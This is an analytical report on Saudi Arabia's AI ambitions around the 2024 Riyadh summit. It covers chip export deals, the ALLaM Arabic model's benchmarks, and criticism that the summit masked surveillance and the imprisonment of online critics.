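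The approval is also small next to HUMAIN's ambitions. A one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute, so 35,000 would fill about 7% of one. On the day of the approval, HUMAIN said it planned to buy 600,000. The US also made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the institute has urged the US to publish them so that companies know how to comply.

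In October 2026 HUMAIN and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more GPUs, with deployment starting in the last quarter of the year. HUMAIN gave no contract value, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts planned are for an unnamed American customer. Added to the first 18,000, the new GPUs would make about 45,000. That seems to be more than the 2025 approval covers, so HUMAIN will probably need further US permission if it doesn't already have it.

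That permission may now be harder to get. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personal relationships with Gulf leaders, stepped down in November 2026. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that some in Congress are using the turmoil at the company to push for stricter controls on chip exports. The analysts she interviewed expect Nvidia to keep its existing Gulf contracts, but one, Sam Winter-Levy, expects fewer big new announcements.

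### Between the US and China

A regular participant told Semafor that there were noticeably fewer Chinese attendees at the 2024 summit than at previous ones. Semafor's reporter saw only a handful in the exhibition hall, where Huawei and Alibaba had stands but few other Chinese companies did. This is weak evidence of a trend, but it fits with what people familiar with Saudi policy told Semafor. They said the government was limiting its involvement with Chinese firms while keeping open the option of working more closely with them if the US refused to sell it the best chips.

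The head of Alat, a Saudi state-backed company that invests in semiconductors and AI, had said the company would end partnerships with China if they caused doubts in the US, according to Tsai and Chen in *Saudi Arabia to purchase Nvidia's high-end chips in 2025*. Groq had also chosen not to sell to Chinese companies.

Yet the kingdom had not cut its ties with Huawei, and SDAIA signed an agreement with the company at the same summit. This could be compatible with buying Nvidia chips, because the US was mainly worried about who could access them, and a country can buy cloud services or training from Huawei without giving it that access. Huawei's own AI chips became a riskier purchase in May 2025, when the US Commerce Department announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls (Fortune, 2025).

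Saudi Arabia seems to have chosen the US for its most advanced chips, but it still uses Chinese AI. Aramco has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025).

### ALLaM

SDAIA promoted ALLaM as the world's most advanced Arabic language model. The best evidence on this claim is *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024), a paper the model's own developers published two months before the summit.

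ALLaM was a family of four models. SDAIA's researchers built three of them, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on Llama 2, an English-centred model that Meta had released for others to use. They trained the fourth, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch.

Llama 2 often split Arabic words into single letters, so Arabic text took many more tokens than necessary. This slowed training and use, and reduced how much text the model could consider at once. The researchers added a vocabulary of Arabic tokens. They started each new token from the average of what Llama 2 had already learned about the pieces it would have split that token into. The model learned Arabic much faster this way than from random starting values.

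They continued training on a mixture that was 55% English and 45% Arabic, with 1.2 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and half as many for the largest. There wasn't enough good Arabic text, so they machine-translated English books, web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles until translations made up half of the Arabic. The translations helped the model keep its English while it learned Arabic. But the researchers also wanted ALLaM to reflect the culture of the Arabic-speaking world, which seems hard to teach with text translated from English.

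The paper compares the largest ALLaM with other models on eight Arabic tests. Jais, in the last column, is an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi.

| Test (score out of 100) | ALLaM 70B | Llama 3 70B | Jais 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, written in Arabic | 75.9 | 36.3 | 62.4 |
| General knowledge, translated from English | 62.2 | 60.1 | 30.2 |
| School exams | 58.5 | 58.5 | 51.2 |
| Saudi national exams | 78.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |
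| Truthfulness | 38.4 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| Cultural values | 79.0 | 80.3 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics | 56.8 | 59.7 | 32.5 |
| Common sense | 57.9 | 45.8 | 88.4 |

Bari and colleagues count ALLaM as best on the first five tests, including one tie. It was clearly ahead of Jais on most tests, but its lead over Llama 3, a general model from Meta, was usually small. The main exceptions are common sense, where ALLaM led by 12 points, and the test in the first row. The measurement in that row is probably wrong, because a much smaller version of Llama 3 scored 54 on the same test.

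The researchers also asked people to compare answers to 70 Arabic questions, each with a follow-up. The raters ranked OpenAI's GPT-4 first and the 13-billion-parameter ALLaM second, roughly level with a much larger model from the Canadian company Cohere. This is an impressive result for ALLaM's size, but it supports SDAIA's claim only if "Arabic model" means a model built specifically for Arabic.

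ALLaM's position has probably worsened since, because the leading general models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4, which the raters already preferred to ALLaM. The May 2025 review *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* repeats ALLaM's good benchmark results but notes that the model still had difficulty with the many Arabic dialects. There seems to be no public test from 2026 comparing the current ALLaM with the best general models in Arabic, so it could still lead on some dialects or Saudi subjects.

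SDAIA's agreements on ALLaM mostly made the model easier to get. IBM had already put it on its watsonx platform in May 2024, and at the summit Microsoft added it to its Azure cloud, so customers could use ALLaM without running it on their own machines. According to *SDAIA, NVIDIA Join Forces to Boost AI Innovation with ALLaM Model* (Ranjan, 2024), Nvidia contributed software for building applications with the model, including a tool for restricting its output. Hosting a model costs a cloud platform little, so these agreements aren't evidence of wide use or demand.

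Groq's Dammam site also hosted ALLaM, and Ross and Amin demonstrated the model running there in February 2025. After HUMAIN launched that May, it took over ALLaM from SDAIA and built a consumer chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, on it. By September 2026, HUMAIN was preparing to sell shares to the public but had not announced a date or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). SDAIA paid for ALLaM's early development as a public project, and any profit from the model would now go to HUMAIN and its shareholders.

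### Aramco's other agreements

Aramco signed MoUs with four of Nvidia's smaller competitors: Cerebras and SambaNova from the US, and FuriosaAI and Rebellions from South Korea. Under the Cerebras MoU, the most specific of the four, Aramco was to put Cerebras machines into its cloud business, according to Data Center Dynamics. Aramco also presented an AI supercomputer built on Nvidia chips. Its digital arm started an incubator with Qualcomm that offers start-ups technical help, business coaching and training in intellectual property. None of these announcements seems to have included a price.

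## The criticism that the summit served Saudi Arabia's image

The criticism is that Saudi Arabia gained a reputation for responsible AI that its conduct does not support by hosting executives and UN bodies under the theme "AI for the good of humanity". Such a reputation is a kind of soft power, which is influence a state gains through attraction rather than force or payment. Critics have often made this charge, but mostly about Saudi AI policy in general or about a UN forum on internet governance that Riyadh hosted three months later. Very little published criticism seems to be about the summit itself.

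### Comment on the summit

The most relevant outside comment on the summit was positive. As it opened, Alexa Parks of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that the presence of so many large technology companies was "a real victory for Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions" and showed how seriously the industry took Riyadh. She also said that authoritarian government helped by allowing quick policymaking and stable long-term investment.

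This supports half of the charge. If Parks is right, the companies raised the country's standing by attending, whatever they said on stage. But she meant its standing as a place to do business, and she didn't accuse the government of hiding anything.

Saudi officials have been open about wanting that standing. SDAIA's preview presented the summit as part of the crown prince's AI ambitions. That December the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, spoke of a commitment to "lead the global transformation in this field by example", according to the ministry's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024). Most governments that host AI summits probably hope for something similar, so the criticism depends on whether Saudi Arabia sets a good example.

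On 6 September 2024, four days before the summit opened, more than 40 organisations called on Saudi Arabia to release everyone it had imprisoned for online speech. A joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2024) repeated the demand in December, ahead of the UN forum. Activists may have found the forum a better target because the UN could have chosen another host, while SDAIA's summit was always going to be in Riyadh.

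### Prison sentences and spyware

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gave Saudi Arabia 25 points out of 100 for internet freedom in *Freedom on the Net 2025*. These cases come from that edition and from the longer 2024 edition:

| Person | What the case was about | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Muhammad al-Ghamdi | Activity on X and YouTube, with 10 followers | Death in 2023, later replaced by 30 years |
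| Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a cartoonist (a different man) | Cartoons deemed insulting to the authorities | 23 years |
| Nourah al-Qahtani | Using the internet to "tear" the country's social fabric | 45 years |
| Salma al-Shehab | Following activists on X and sharing their posts | 27 years, then a 27-year travel ban |
| Manahel al-Otaibi | Posts on women's rights and photos in "immodest" clothing | 11 years |
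| Ahmed al-Doush, a British citizen | A deleted post | 10 years |

A Saudi court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi to 30 years in prison in September 2024, the month of the summit. In June 2025 Saudi Arabia executed Turki al-Jasser, an online journalist whom a court had convicted of terrorism and treason for writing about subjects such as Palestine and women's rights.

After the summit, Saudi authorities freed dozens of imprisoned social media users and activists between December 2024 and February 2025, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*. But some then faced travel bans, and arrests for peaceful speech continued throughout 2025. State Media Monitor reports that the country fell from 162nd to 176th of 180 in Reporters Without Borders' 2026 press freedom index. Freedom House cut the next edition of its internet survey to 38 countries, and the overview, *Seismic Shifts on the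 Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), doesn't discuss Saudi Arabia, so the country's 2025 score may be the latest.

Most of the evidence on spyware predates the summit. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that someone had targeted Saudi activists with software from the Israeli company NSO Group, whose Pegasus program can take over a phone. It also found that Saudi authorities were probably using a rival product, Predator, by 2021. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* says Pegasus reportedly infected the phones of friends and relatives of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi days before Saudi agents killed him in 2018. A 2021 US intelligence report concluded that the crown prince, who chairs SDAIA's board, had approved the killing. He has denied ordering it.

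This is strong evidence that the state punishes peaceful speech and spies on its critics, but weaker evidence about its use of AI. The courts punished people for what they had posted, phone spyware can work without AI, and these accounts include no claim that SDAIA took part in the cases.

AI could make this kind of repression much easier, though. It isn't clear how the authorities noticed an account with ten followers, but a language model could search millions of such accounts for criticism. Riyadh's municipality has already put more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", according to the Arab Center, and the state decides what counts as irregular. In February 2024, the state-backed company Alat announced a $200 million partnership with Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance technology, for use in smart cities.

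### What SDAIA's principles require

SDAIA has a good reply on paper. Its AI Ethics Principles of 2023 say that AI systems should respect human rights and should not be used for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) or mass surveillance. The principles also generally rule out designing systems that profile individuals or communities.

The Arab Center found that the principles are not legally binding and that SDAIA has no power to enforce them. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes them in *Artificial Intelligence Law* as the country's first "AI legal framework", but another firm, CMS, states in *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* that the country has no law specifically on AI. According to LexisNexis' *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved*, SDAIA is supposed to monitor compliance, but registration is optional and the main incentive is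 a badge for organisations that take part. Legal Community MENA points out that the text reads as obligatory in some places and optional in others.

The data protection law that SDAIA enforces is binding, but Freedom House notes that it also lets the government access data that companies collect. The law therefore protects people better from careless companies than from the state. The Arab Center adds that the Gulf states' AI ethics frameworks exempt security uses, the uses that most worry activists.

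Critics call this ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to feign concern. *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait's AI Partnership*, by the human rights group ECDHR, criticizes praise for Saudi "regulatory leadership", which it says consists mainly of non-binding guidelines designed to attract investment.

UNESCO has been one source of such praise. In May 2025 Lydia Arthur, one of its assistant directors-general, visited SDAIA and ICAIRE, the Riyadh centre that UNESCO had endorsed. She said more countries should adopt the Saudi model of ethical AI, according to Arab News' *UNESCO official visits Saudi AI centers* (2025). The article relies on the Saudi Press Agency, and UNESCO is a partner of ICAIRE, so her praise is not an independent assessment. The partnership did not stop UNESCO's director-general from publicly condemning al-Jasser's execution two months later.

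The rules have also developed since the summit. In April 2026 SDAIA published a national framework for managing AI risks, according to Gowling WLG, and opened a month-long consultation on a Responsible AI Policy. The draft covered government bodies as well as companies and individuals, and required developers to design for privacy, transparency and safety (Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible AI*). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists the policy among recent measures and marks several others as drafts but not this one, which suggests SDAIA had finalised it by July. The policy would be a real answer to the critics if it bound the police and security services and came with penalties.

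### The religious police and the airport gates

On the summit's first day, SDAIA announced two agreements that involve the state's control over people. One covered IT and data management with the Commission for the Promotion of Virtue and the Prevention of Vice, often called the religious police. The other, with the interior ministry and the passport directorate, covered AI "smart gates" at NEOM Bay Airport, which serves the NEOM development in the north-west.

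The first agreement is easy to overinterpret. The commission lost its power to arrest people in 2016, and Arab News doesn't specify what data the agreement covers, who can see it or whether any AI is involved. "Data management" could mean little more than new office software, or it could mean combining records of people's behaviour with other government data.

The airport gates were meant to speed up immigration, and many countries have similar ones. But Saudi Arabia also enforces travel bans on activists and their families at passport control. Officers can do that without AI, so the gates may change little. It is unclear whether either agreement led to a working system. Still, SDAIA announced both at a summit about the good of humanity, and the coverage mentions no safeguards for either.

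### The UN forum in December 2024

The closest comparison to the AI summit is the UN's Internet Governance Forum, held in Riyadh in December 2024, which had a similar theme and many of the same official claims. It drew more than 9,000 participants from 170 countries, according to Context's *HRW condemns 'censorship' at UN internet forum in Riyadh*. The main difference is that campaigners had a right to take part in the forum. More than 70 organisations had asked the UN in October 2023 to move it. The Global Network Initiative's *Prioritizing Human Rights in IGF Host Selection* (2024) warned that meeting in Riyadh gave the impression that UN bodies and participants were ignoring abuses.

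The government used the opening to announce the Riyadh Declaration on AI, digital identity and online safety. The declaration calls for AI that is fair, inclusive and accountable, and for everyone in the world to have access to a digital ID by 2030. Digital IDs can help people who have no papers get healthcare or a bank account. They can also make it harder to speak anonymously, which matters in Saudi Arabia, where people already have to give fingerprints to get a SIM card.

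The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Riyadh Declaration* (2024) warns against "unauthorized surveillance", which excludes surveillance the state has authorised. It promises policies against misinformation, and Saudi law already allows up to five years in prison for spreading rumours online. The declaration never mentions human rights or freedom of expression, whereas the Internet Governance Forum's own summary, *IGF Riyadh messages*, states that AI must uphold "human rights, democratic values and the rule of law".

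*Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters*, an article in Computer Weekly, quotes Duaa Dhainy of the European Saudi Organisation for Human Rights as saying, "Saudi Arabia uses technology to maintain power, not to benefit humanity." She found the call for transparency especially strange because her organisation gets no answer when it asks how many people are on death row. Freedom House accused the government of using the forum to "sanitise its track record". The UN told the magazine that Saudi Arabia hadn't asked other countries to back the declaration and that the Secretary-General had no plans to do so.

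Part of the declaration responds to a real problem. Alswaha spoke of unequal access to algorithms, data and computing power, and poorer countries do have little of these. SMEX, a digital rights group otherwise very critical of Gulf governments, argues that Western systems often misunderstand Arabic dialects and that Meta has removed too many legitimate Arabic posts. It thinks models trained in the region could serve people better and even protect speech. But that depends on who controls them. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) warns that, without safeguards, investment in the state-backed HUMAIN and its language model will further restrict online debate.

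The worst dispute was over a workshop on the UN's cybercrime treaty. Lina al-Hathloul of the Saudi rights group ALQST spoke by video because she feared arrest if she attended in person. Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* (2025) reports that the forum's secretariat deleted the recording and transcript the next day. In January it posted an edited video that left out much of what she had said about imprisoned activists and Saudi law.

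UN officials also told Joey Shea, the Human Rights Watch researcher who moderated the workshop, that the host government had complained about her and wanted her badge revoked, but she kept it. Secretariat staff confiscated Amnesty International's leaflets about al-Otaibi and about a woman jailed in Angola. In another session, hackers streamed pornography just after a speaker mentioned Khashoggi's killing. Nobody has identified the hackers, and the UN said anyone could join the meeting online.

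It is unclear how much of this was the Saudi government's doing. The secretariat said it acted independently, under a code of conduct that tells speakers to discuss issues rather than particular governments or people. Some evidence supports this. The UN had told campaigners not to single out leaders, according to Eco-Business' *Cradle of freedom?*, and taking the Angolan leaflets fits a general rule better than a Saudi request. But the workshop also discussed Latin American countries, and the secretariat cut only the references to Saudi Arabia. It also didn't deny that the host had asked for Shea's removal. ALQST's *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024) says the secretariat confirmed there had been pressure to remove the recording.

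The UN defended the choice of host by arguing that a global consensus on digital rights requires dialogue with all countries. The forum did give critics a rare chance to speak in the kingdom. Al-Hathloul said it was her first since her sister's arrest in 2018, and some campaigners hadn't been there for a decade. International attention may have contributed to the prisoner releases that began that December, but Freedom House doesn't link them to the forum, and later arrests suggest that any influence was limited.

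The case for engagement is weaker for the AI summit. SDAIA chose the programme, and its published speaker lists and daily reports include executives, officials and academics but no Saudi human rights group. Guests could influence their hosts on human rights only by raising the subject, and there is no record of anyone on stage mentioning the prisoners. There are also no reports of censorship at the summit, perhaps because no one said anything the organisers would have wanted to censor.

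### Telling image-building from policy

A summit can improve a country's image and produce real policy at the same time. SDAIA put its ethics principles out for public consultation during the 2022 summit (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation*, 2022), finished them a year later and has kept issuing rules since. It would have little reason to do so much dull regulatory work between summits if it only wanted publicity, and the policy seems real for companies that build or use AI in the kingdom.

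The better test is whether the government accepts limits on itself, because it would have to give something up. Good evidence would include a binding ban on mass surveillance that covers the security services, a court or independent regulator that can hear complaints against SDAIA, or a published case of SDAIA refusing to build a system for another ministry. Publishing the terms of the agreement with the religious police would be a small start. None of this seems to have happened, so the charge looks mostly right about state surveillance.

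The next summit, now due in September 2027, would allow an easier test. SDAIA could invite ALQST and guarantee that its staff could come and go safely, then publish the full recording of what they said.
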